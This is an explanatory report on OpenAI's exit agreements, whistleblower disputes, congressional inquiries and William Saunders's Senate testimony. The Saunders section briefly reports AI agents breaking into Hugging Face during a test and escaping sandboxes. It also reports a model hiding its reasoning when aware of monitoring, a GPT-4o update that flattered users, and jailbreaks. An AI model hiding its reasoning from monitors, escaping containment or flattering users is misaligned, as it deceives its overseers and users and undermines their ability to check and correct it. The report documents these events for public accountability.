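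The criticism applies more to the law than to the former staff, who had listed inequality and misinformation alongside extinction and proposed no minimum number of deaths. Some of the narrowing came from late bargaining with industry, when the bill's sponsor made or accepted amendments that restricted who qualified and what they could report, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other OpenAI staff have objected to more immediate harms. In February 2026, a researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. News also emerged that week that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male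 colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

The former staff's motives are harder to judge. A New York Magazine article that Mowshowitz quotes dismissed the AI industry's talk of apocalypse as "just another pitch". The writer was criticizing executives such as Altman, but people who worked for them can expect the same suspicion. At least two of the former staff had a financial reason to stay quiet. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his vested equity, and Aschenbrenner says he turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he would have had to sign OpenAI's exit documents to get it. But Aschenbrenner has a grievance against OpenAI for firing him, and Saunders and Ziegler now work for Anthropic, a competitor. They took those jobs after signing the letter, which asked the same of every frontier AI company, including Anthropic.

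Some of the former staff also hold strong beliefs about where AI is heading, which may affect how they interpret what they saw. This matters more for some claims than others. Kokotajlo's account of the exit contract rested on paperwork that reporters could read. His account of Microsoft's tests in India was second-hand. Microsoft at first denied it but later admitted that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without the safety board's approval.

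### Points of disagreement

- Content: The signatories would let staff reveal confidential information about a risk if other processes had failed. Achiam would keep public discussion to material that is not confidential. Bullock would protect some confidential reports, provided they go to the government or stay inside the company.
- Recipient: The signatories want staff to be able to reach an independent expert organization and, as a last resort, the public. Bullock would leave out private groups and the press. OpenAI does let outside evaluators in, but wants to decide which ones and what they see.
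- Threshold of danger: The letter sets none. Bullock and Arnold favour a "substantial and specific danger", and SB 53 generally requires a catastrophic one.
- Who judges: Under the letter, an employee could decide for herself that the company's process had failed, at least at first. OpenAI would leave the decision to its managers and board. Bullock would leave it to officials, who may not have the power to do anything about the danger.

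## The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had conceded much of the Right to Warn letter's first principle, on criticism and vested benefits, before the letter appeared. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticize it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Within a week, OpenAI had apologized and begun to release them from the promise. The dispute is well documented because Piper obtained the contracts and reproduced the important ones in her follow-up report for Vox.

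### How the terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave the holder a share of future profits through a holding company called Aestas. A grant normally vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. Employees often expected most of their pay to come from equity, and they tended to think of vested units as theirs for good. But because OpenAI was a private company, holders could in practice turn units into cash only through a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranged.

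The rules on equity were in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to departing staff were a letter and a contract called a General Release. For an employee who resigned, the terms worked like this:

1. Her unvested units lapsed on her last day.
2. She had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, in a form acceptable to the company. If she did not, her vested units fell to zero, backdated to the day she left, and she had to repay anything the company had since paid out on them.
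3. The release itself became void if she did not sign it within seven days.
4. By signing, she gave up her legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed. In return she kept her vested units, which she had already earned.
5. She also agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its officers, its directors or its investors to anyone else, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This non-disparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true statements.
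6. She had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, her tax adviser, her accountant and her immediate family.
7. If she broke these promises, OpenAI could recover the units and its legal fees, through private arbitration.

A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims. An employee who read the equity agreement carefully when she joined would have expected to sign a release when she left, but probably not a lifelong ban on criticism. The published pages of the agreement do not mention non-disparagement. The phrase "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" let OpenAI add a non-disparagement clause later.

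According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. The agreement's wording is a little narrower, since it keeps the "terms" and the settlement amount confidential. In practice this made little difference, because a former employee could hardly explain her silence without revealing one of the terms.

OpenAI had powers over equity beyond the 60-day rule. It could remove someone from the holding company, and cancel her vested units, if it decided in good faith that her membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described this power as covering any employee the company terminated, but the clause was narrower, because simply no longer working at OpenAI was not a ground for cancelling units. Still, a critic could reasonably worry that the company would judge her membership "materially adverse". The company could also buy back a former employee's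 units at fair market value at any time, and its manager decided who could sell in a tender offer.

In emails that Vox obtained, one departing employee asked for an extra week to review the exit papers, and a company representative answered that the employee had to sign the release within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks. OpenAI warned in reply that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

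A third employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers that instead warned he would not be eligible for future tender offers. He would still have owned his units but might have been unable to sell them.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk when he left in April 2024. If he signed the release, he would keep the units but could not criticize OpenAI or tell anyone why he couldn't. He refused, even though the 60-day rule would then reduce the units to zero. Because he had not accepted the secrecy clause, he could talk about the choice in public, while people who had signed would risk their own equity by doing so.

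Piper reported in May that Kokotajlo confirmed he had to surrender his equity. But he ultimately kept it, under the terms of a memo that OpenAI sent to former employees on 23 May. In the memo, which CNBC saw, OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". This covered people like Kokotajlo who had not signed.

OpenAI has always said that it never took back anyone's vested equity, and no known case contradicts this. But the threat could work even if the company never carried it out. Most former employees gave in to the pressure, according to Vox, and Kokotajlo had no reason in April to think the company was bluffing.

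### What Altman knew

Sam Altman apologized on X on 18 May, the day after the first report. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which he said OpenAI had never used. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

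Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published parts of the Aestas agreement. It is dated 10 April 2023, and Altman's signature appears on it three times. The pages he signed for include the 60-day rule and the company's control over tender offers.

The agreement proves that Altman approved a contract under which former employees would lose vested equity unless they signed a release. It does not prove that he had read the clause or remembered it a year later, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have drafted. The published pages do not mention the non-disparagement clause or the pressure to sign, so they do not show that he knew about either. Other executives' names appeared on the exit papers, with Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, on the letter and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, on the release.

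Altman's "this" is ambiguous. If he meant that he did not know how staff were using the provision against departing employees, the agreement does not contradict him. If he meant that he did not know the provision existed, he had signed away his employees' security without noticing, which is not very reassuring when he asks the public to trust his company's safety promises. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

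The evidence about Kwon is stronger because the exit letter with his signature plainly told employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. He wrote that the delay in noticing the problem "is on me", but it is hard to see how the company's top lawyer could have missed the letter's purpose.

### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's first response dealt only with equity. A spokesperson told Piper that the company would not cancel vested equity if people declined to sign. People close to OpenAI thought this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The response offered nothing to people who had already signed and were keeping their promise not to criticize the company.

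On 22 May OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". In its memo the next day, it added that it would not enforce other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms that people might have signed. Non-solicitation terms restrict former employees from recruiting their old colleagues.

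OpenAI may have been working on the problem before the press reported it, as Kwon's message suggests, but it had announced no release before Piper's first article. Altman apologized the next day and offered to fix the problem for any former employee who had signed an old agreement, was worried about it and contacted him. He did not announce a general release. Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked contracts almost certainly made the change faster and broader.

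The wording of the release varied. Former employees compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. One, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before it gave staff equity, was released from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but not from the rest of the agreement, including the duty to keep it secret. This person didn't feel free to disclose the release publicly, so they asked the personnel department for permission and received it. Another commenter quoted an email in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covered the whole contract, including the secrecy terms, but it stated only OpenAI's intention, which could change.

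Beth Barnes, who had signed the release, questioned whether OpenAI's informal email to her had legally changed the contract, which allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. The question probably matters little in practice. Her lawyers thought the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued someone after publicly promising not to.

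Some commenters on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* doubted that OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, since few had said so. Piper replied that she was "quite confident" it had. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the change later told her they were free, many others confirmed it, and she had heard from nobody who had been refused. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive an email, but OpenAI released them when they asked. The exceptions were mutual agreements, which she said included Ilya Sutskever's and probably those of Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI.

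OpenAI's promise not to cancel units did not take away the manager's power to decide who could sell them. The company told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. This statement addressed people who had joined a competitor, but not people who had refused to sign or had criticized the company, and it did not commit OpenAI to continuing the practice. Limits on transferring units also affected Barnes, who had wanted to give hers away. OpenAI did not let her donate them or pass them to another employee, so she had to wait for one of the company's sales.

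### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic changed its own contracts soon afterwards. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing these terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed them was free to say so, he wrote, and the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

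The work began nine days after OpenAI's memo, so the publicity about OpenAI probably influenced it. Anthropic's terms had been much less coercive, because an employee can normally turn down severance without losing what she has already earned. But some of its agreements had also left people unsure whether they could mention the agreements, and its promise not to enforce old ones was narrower than OpenAI's, since it covered safety concerns but not criticism in general.

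### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. The complaint is confidential, but a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair from Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, is public. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes the letter's description of his clients as "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers. Outsiders therefore do not know whether any of them had worked on safety.

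The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained that the rule prohibits companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report violates the rule. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* noted that the SEC's rules also apply to privately held companies such as OpenAI.

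Kohn's law firm, KKC, listed four alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The General Release that Vox published gives some idea of how strong each allegation was, though the whistleblowers had also given the SEC other contracts.

| Alleged violation | Matching terms in the published release |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC | The clause had no specific exception for the SEC. Another paragraph let employees give information to any federal agency. |
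| Requiring the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities | Disclosing company information required the chief operating officer's written consent. The paragraph on federal agencies probably overrode this, but did not mention it. |
| Secrecy about agreements that themselves violated securities law | Employees had to keep the terms secret forever, except where the law required disclosure or protected a right that they could not waive. |
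| Making employees waive whistleblower awards | Employees could take part in an agency's investigation but gave up money that might result from it. |

The allegation about awards matches the release most closely. One paragraph waived only money "from OpenAI", so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't cover SEC whistleblower awards, which the SEC pays from its own fund. But another paragraph waived any monetary recovery if an agency pursued a claim on the employee's behalf. Kohn's letter cited several companies that the SEC had punished over similar waivers.

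The allegations about consent and non-disparagement look weaker against this document because one paragraph preserved the right to talk to agencies. A lawyer would find that paragraph and might conclude that an employee could safely go to the SEC. But the ban on disclosing company information did not mention agencies, so an employee with seven days to sign and no lawyer might well conclude that going to the SEC was unsafe.

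Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for the improper ones and require it to tell current and former staff about their right to report. OpenAI replied that it had already removed non-disparagement terms and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Those measures would not necessarily have prevented a penalty. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned KBR, an engineering company, over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact the people who had signed it.

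No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these contracts has become public. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it is unclear whether it rejected the complaint, decided not to act or never looked closely. Even a successful case would have done little for most safety staff, because the rule covers only reports about securities violations.

### Questions from Congress

Three groups of lawmakers wrote to Altman that summer. On 22 July, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent him twelve questions. They asked whether OpenAI would honor its pledge of 20 percent of its computing power and stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to remove any other terms it could use to penalize critics, such as by keeping them out of tender offers.

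Kwon answered on 31 July. He said OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. On tender offers, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, whatever people had or had not signed. The senators had asked about selling equity, which his answer did not cover, so the company remained free to exclude a critic from a sale. It probably would not have done so after such bad publicity, which makes it odd that Kwon did not rule it out.

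Kwon also wrote that the computing pledge had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". That was fair, but the original pledge was for aligning superintelligence. He now described it as a commitment to "AI safety", which could also include more ordinary work on current products.

In a letter to OpenAI on 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked for copies of the revised contracts and details of any SEC investigations since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. This was a good way to test the complaint, because the answers would show whether OpenAI had treated its consent as necessary. A low number of requests would have been hard to interpret, though, because employees who thought they needed permission might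 have been afraid to ask.

Grassley's staff had already asked for employment agreements in July. OpenAI had not provided them when he wrote, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a republished Washington Post report. Altman responded on X that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

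A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI whether its employee handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The company had told the Schatz group that the handbook let staff report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan also asked for copies of the notices OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July, and of the contracts it had revised. An employee deciding whether to report something would need the same information, since a company can usually rewrite a handbook more easily than a signed contract.

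These letters were not subpoenas, so OpenAI could choose what to hand over. But in response, the company repeated its promises in writing to senators, which would make the promises more embarrassing to break.

### How far the contracts silenced people

The contracts were very effective at preventing disclosure of their own terms. According to Kwon, the equity provision had existed since 2019, but the public learned about the terms only in 2024, after Kokotajlo refused to sign. It is much harder to tell how much other criticism the contracts prevented, because outsiders can't distinguish people who are keeping quiet under a contract from those who have nothing to say.

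Some former employees spoke more freely from late May. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her resignation on 22 May, the day OpenAI promised the releases. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that she shared Jan Leike's concerns and added her own about decision-making, accountability and transparency. William Saunders, who resigned in February, did not publicly explain why until that summer. The timing is consistent with the contracts having held people back, but also with people feeling safer once others were speaking. Leike had criticized OpenAI on 17 May without waiting for a release.

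Barnes wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the possibility of losing money had never affected her decisions. She was fairly sure it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She had also assumed the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Still, she said signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted to be known for keeping her agreements.

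Barnes thought that confidentiality agreements, informal pressure and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts did more to discourage criticism. OpenAI's release in May did not change any of these. Later events were mostly consistent with her view. Piper noted that the overwhelming majority of recipients of the email made no immediate public comment. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, wrote that even Kokotajlo had revealed little about safety that the world needed to know, and that most of the criticism was about the contracts themselves. There may have been little to reveal, but Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

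The contracts may have done more harm by creating hidden conflicts of interest. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed at least 12 former employees who worked on AI policy and 6 who worked on safety evaluations, some in senior positions. The post suggested that those who had been released should say so, which would make the silence of anyone still bound more noticeable. Not everyone on the list had been bound. Piper wrote that Geoffrey Irving, the research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, had never been offered such an agreement.

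Former staff disagreed about how much the non-disparagement clause mattered. One, who had been bound until recently and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, doubted that it had constrained people much in their official work. He imagined that many had been prepared to ignore it or had forgotten it, and he wanted evidence that it had changed someone's statements before anyone called it a breach of trust. Another commenter answered that such evidence would be almost impossible to find, since the effect would be things people didn't say or do. Both have a point, but the second matters more for people who evaluate AI companies or advise governments about them, because the public needs to know about a promise not to criticize OpenAI before relying on their judgement, whether or not the promise affected it. The first commenter himself suggested that people taking up independent leadership positions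 should state that they have no conflict of interest, including any legal obligation to a company.

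## William Saunders's Senate testimony, and how its claims have held up

OpenAI's executives answered the lawmakers who wrote to Altman in the summer of 2024. On 17 September, William Saunders, a researcher who had resigned from the company's Superalignment team that February, testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican.

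The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. Senator Blumenthal's office said in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that it was meant to explore ways to protect consumers and to learn from people with firsthand experience of the industry. Altman had testified to the same subcommittee the year before. Hawley said the executives who had appeared always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said, and he hoped these witnesses would test the executives' promises.

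### The other witnesses

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists three witnesses besides Saunders. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face but spoke for herself. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

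None of the four witnesses trusted AI companies to regulate themselves, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. Mitchell said that companies usually made critical decisions without their responsible-AI staff in the room. She and Harris both said that such staff struggle to win promotion because they cannot prove that a harm they prevented would otherwise have happened. Neither had worked at OpenAI, so their accounts suggest that the pressures Saunders described were common in the industry. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, noted the witnesses' shared view that it was not too late to act.

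The witnesses disagreed more about which dangers mattered. Saunders and Toner concentrated on AGI. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and she thought the pursuit of AGI "might be inherently problematic". She preferred systems built for particular tasks, which developers can test more rigorously. Harris was mainly worried about faked election material and sexual images of children, but he had met researchers at conferences who feared human extinction and found that they wanted almost the same laws as he did.

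Toner was also more guarded about OpenAI than Saunders. Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance that the company tested its systems extensively before release, and asked her whether it was accurate. She said one could accurately describe OpenAI's activities that way, but "the question is how much is enough", and who decides. In her view, whether OpenAI was doing enough depended on how quickly its research advanced.

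### What Saunders claimed

In his written testimony, Saunders made five claims that someone could in principle check.

| Claim | Public before the hearing? | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is plausible in as little as three years | Yes, others had made similar forecasts | Not yet due: the period ends in September 2027 |
| OpenAI's o1 is the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk | Yes, from OpenAI's own tests | Borne out |
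| For long periods, hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | No | Not checkable from outside |
| OpenAI repeatedly put deployment before rigour | Partly | Largely borne out |
| The Superalignment team struggled to get resources | Yes | Borne out for computing power |

### The three-year forecast

Saunders used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He said significant gaps remained. AI systems have improved very quickly since then, but by early December 2026 none clearly met that definition.

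Saunders's forecast was more modest than press coverage tended to suggest. When Blumenthal asked for predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders put "at least a 10% chance" on something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years, according to Hendrix's transcript. He added that it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years. The Decoder's headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, gave only the shorter period.

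A forecast of 10 percent is hard to prove wrong. Suppose Saunders's "at least 10%" means exactly 10 percent, and a sceptic gave the same event a 1 percent chance. If the event has not happened by September 2027, the sceptic will have assigned 99 percent to the actual outcome and Saunders 90 percent, which is only slight evidence that the sceptic was the better judge. If it has happened, Saunders will have given it ten times the sceptic's probability. A system could also be catastrophically dangerous without being able to do most jobs, so his two statements may not come true together.

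As evidence of rapid progress, Saunders cited o1, a model OpenAI had announced five days earlier. He had trained for years as a teenager for an international computer science competition, and he told the senators that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. He did not mention that the gold-medal score depended on relaxing the contest's rules. According to OpenAI's announcement, a version of o1 with extra training in programming ranked only around the middle of the field under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and reached the gold-medal score when allowed 10,000. Saunders therefore overstated the progress in September 2024, though it was real, and OpenAI reported a gold-medal score under the normal limit the following year.

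### Biological weapons

Saunders said o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This closely follows the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI rated the risk "medium", the first time it had given a model that rating for biological and chemical weapons. It also reported that o1 did not enable non-experts to create such threats, because they would still need laboratory skills. Saunders did not mention this limit in his prepared statement, though he specified that the help was for experts.

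Under questioning, Saunders said the next level of risk would be a system that could start to help novices make biological weapons, and that OpenAI was not ready for one. In July 2025, less than a year after he called o1 a first step, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could give a novice meaningful help, but it no longer ruled out the possibility.

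It is harder to say whether OpenAI was ready. Saunders had pointed out that people could jailbreak every existing AI system, or talk it into giving forbidden advice, and that companies would need to solve this before releasing a model with dangerous knowledge. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with added safeguards. Outsiders can test such safeguards only as far as the company allows, and a lack of known attacks would not prove that they work.

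### Cyberattacks and hidden misbehavior

Saunders also warned, without giving dates, that AGI might carry out cyberattacks autonomously and that future systems might manipulate their supervisors or "hide misbehavior until deployed". Some of this has already happened without AGI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any deployment. The damage fell far short of the catastrophe he had in mind.

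The signs of concealment are less clear-cut. In a September 2026 letter reproduced by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal noted that OpenAI had called its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "less monitorable" when launching it that month. He wrote that OpenAI had also disclosed signs that the model hid its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. This is close to what Saunders described, but OpenAI found the problem itself and reported it at launch, which counts in its favor.

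Saunders told the senators that the Superalignment team "had to figure it out as we went along". OpenAI was still figuring it out in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had told two House Democrats its engineers were building systems to shut down misbehaving AI automatically. Until those systems are ready, alerts go to human staff, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

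### Who could have taken GPT-4

Saunders's most specific claim about OpenAI concerned security. He testified that while he worked there, there were long periods when vulnerabilities "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems. Asked later about incentives, he attributed this to a goal OpenAI called "maintaining research velocity", saying the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

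Other evidence makes this plausible. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024) discusses a New York Times report, published two months before the hearing, that a hacker had got into a forum for OpenAI employees. The company had told its staff but not the public. Aschenbrenner had also complained of weak security. But a hacker reading staff discussions is a different problem from an engineer copying a model, and Saunders did not say that anyone had taken one.

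Checking Saunders's claim would require records of who had access to GPT-4 before February 2024 and what the controls would have stopped. OpenAI has not published them. Later criticism concerns weaknesses other than the risk of people stealing a model, which Saunders warned about in 2024. In September 2026, Representative Casar's office accused OpenAI of "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" over AI agents getting out of sandboxes, which isolate programs from other systems.

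No senator asked Saunders about the vulnerabilities at the hearing. Senators could have asked when he noticed them, whom he told and how long the company took to respond. The answers would have been of little use to a thief. If his confidentiality obligations kept him from answering in public, staff could have asked him in private.

### Deployment before rigour

Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". In answer to a question, he said that the company started talking to customers and promised a release date, and only then decided how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics". *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) describes the same sequence at some unnamed companies and compares it to planning rocket launches that way.

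Toner gave the senators two examples involving OpenAI. One was Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the joint safety board. This is weak evidence for Saunders's claim, since Microsoft made the release. The other was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. Staff had complained that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time. The Washington Post's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024) also mentioned employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed the tests of its latest model.

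OpenAI rejected this account of its priorities. Kwon had assured senators in July that the company was committed to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", NDTV reported. Altman and Brockman had written in their reply to Leike that May that their teams had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely (reproduced on a forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*). Their claim has some support, since OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before its public launch in March 2023.

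Events since the hearing have mostly supported Saunders. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it had launched the update because users in a trial liked it, which it called the wrong decision.

More serious evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, challenged its conversion into a for-profit company. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that Altman's claim was incorrect.

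Murati is not a neutral witness, since she runs another AI company and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, has said that Altman "undermined" her. OpenAI argued that Musk sued to hurt a competitor to his own AI company. The jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about the company's structure, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the jurors believed her about the safety board. If her account is right, somebody at the top of OpenAI was trying to get a model past the people who were supposed to check it, which is a stronger charge than any Saunders made.

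Saunders mainly worried that rushed testing would cause OpenAI to miss an important dangerous capability. The update that made ChatGPT overly flattering comes closest to an example, but it was a fault in behavior, and users noticed it almost at once. A model's ability to help make weapons might be much harder to spot.

### The Superalignment team's resources

Saunders said that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". This was his least surprising claim, because Kahn had already reported the shortage of computing power in May. Kahn reported that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its requests were denied, and that Murati was among the people deciding. The team still published work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources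 said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The claim about resignations fits Leike, who complained publicly about the shortage, better than it fits Sutskever, who gave no such reason. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had not returned to work after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. They thought this hurt the team's access to computing power, so his absence was probably more a cause of the shortage than a result of it. Other safety staff were also leaving, and by August 2024 nearly half of those working on AGI safety had gone, according to a former researcher cited in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

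Whether OpenAI broke its 20 percent pledge is a separate question, because the pledge runs until July 2027. OpenAI could easily show that it had kept the pledge by publishing the amounts, which would be very difficult for anyone else to work out.

### What an insider could add

Much of the testimony repeated what the press had already reported, including the team's lack of computing power, the exit agreements and the hurried tests of GPT-4o. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before it released o1, so he had no obvious inside knowledge of that model. Toner told the same hearing that some people inside AI companies thought AGI could be one to three years away.

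Saunders's firsthand knowledge was mainly of security, how OpenAI set its release dates, and what his colleagues believed. He said many people inside the company talked about risks on a timescale similar to his own. This was useful to senators who suspected that talk of AGI was marketing, since employees have less reason to keep up a sales pitch among themselves. But it showed only that these employees sincerely expected AGI soon, and people who expect that may be more likely to join a company trying to build it.

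Nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim that depended most on inside knowledge. Testimony can help investigators decide which documents to request, but it cannot replace those documents, and a witness still bound by confidentiality may not be able to say exactly where to look.

Saunders's testimony was still useful on points that were already public. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI could dismiss anonymous complaints more easily than sworn testimony from a former member of the team. But Saunders can't be counted as an additional source on the computing shortage, because he may have been one of the people Kahn interviewed.

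### What he asked for

Saunders wanted Congress to make it "safe and easy" for insiders to report problems. He asked for a clear point of contact in government, because employees did not know which officials understood a given issue or could act on it. He also asked for legal protection for people who report harm or risk to society, as well as suspected violations of law. Whistleblower Network News noted that Toner and Mitchell called for whistleblower protections in their opening statements too.

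Mitchell said she had to teach herself when whistleblowing would break a confidentiality agreement. She wanted an agency that worried employees could call with a hypothetical question before risking their jobs. Toner linked the problem to the lack of other rules, which left employees unsure whether the SEC would protect them.

Saunders also wanted the law to require outside testing of AI models before and after release, with the results shared. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models, but the arrangement was voluntary. Toner welcomed the arrangement but warned that its value would depend on timing and access. She expected much of the testing to happen in private, which she thought reasonable, though it would make the results hard for outsiders to judge.

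Saunders wanted lawmakers to set extra requirements in advance that would apply to a developer only once tests showed that its model had a certain dangerous capability. Otherwise, he said, a company might have billions of dollars invested in a system, unresolved safety concerns and no rules for what to do next. Blumenthal asked all the witnesses whether regulation would slow innovation or help China. Saunders answered that a large AI disaster would harm the industry more than regulation would, as Chernobyl had harmed nuclear power, and that a lead over other countries was of little use if they could steal the model.

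He also supported an independent oversight body and compulsory transparency, both of which were in a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had announced a year earlier. Blumenthal had called the framework a blueprint for legislation in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from his office. It would have gone further than Saunders's requests by also requiring companies to obtain licences for high-risk AI development, a requirement Harris endorsed.

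### What the senators did next

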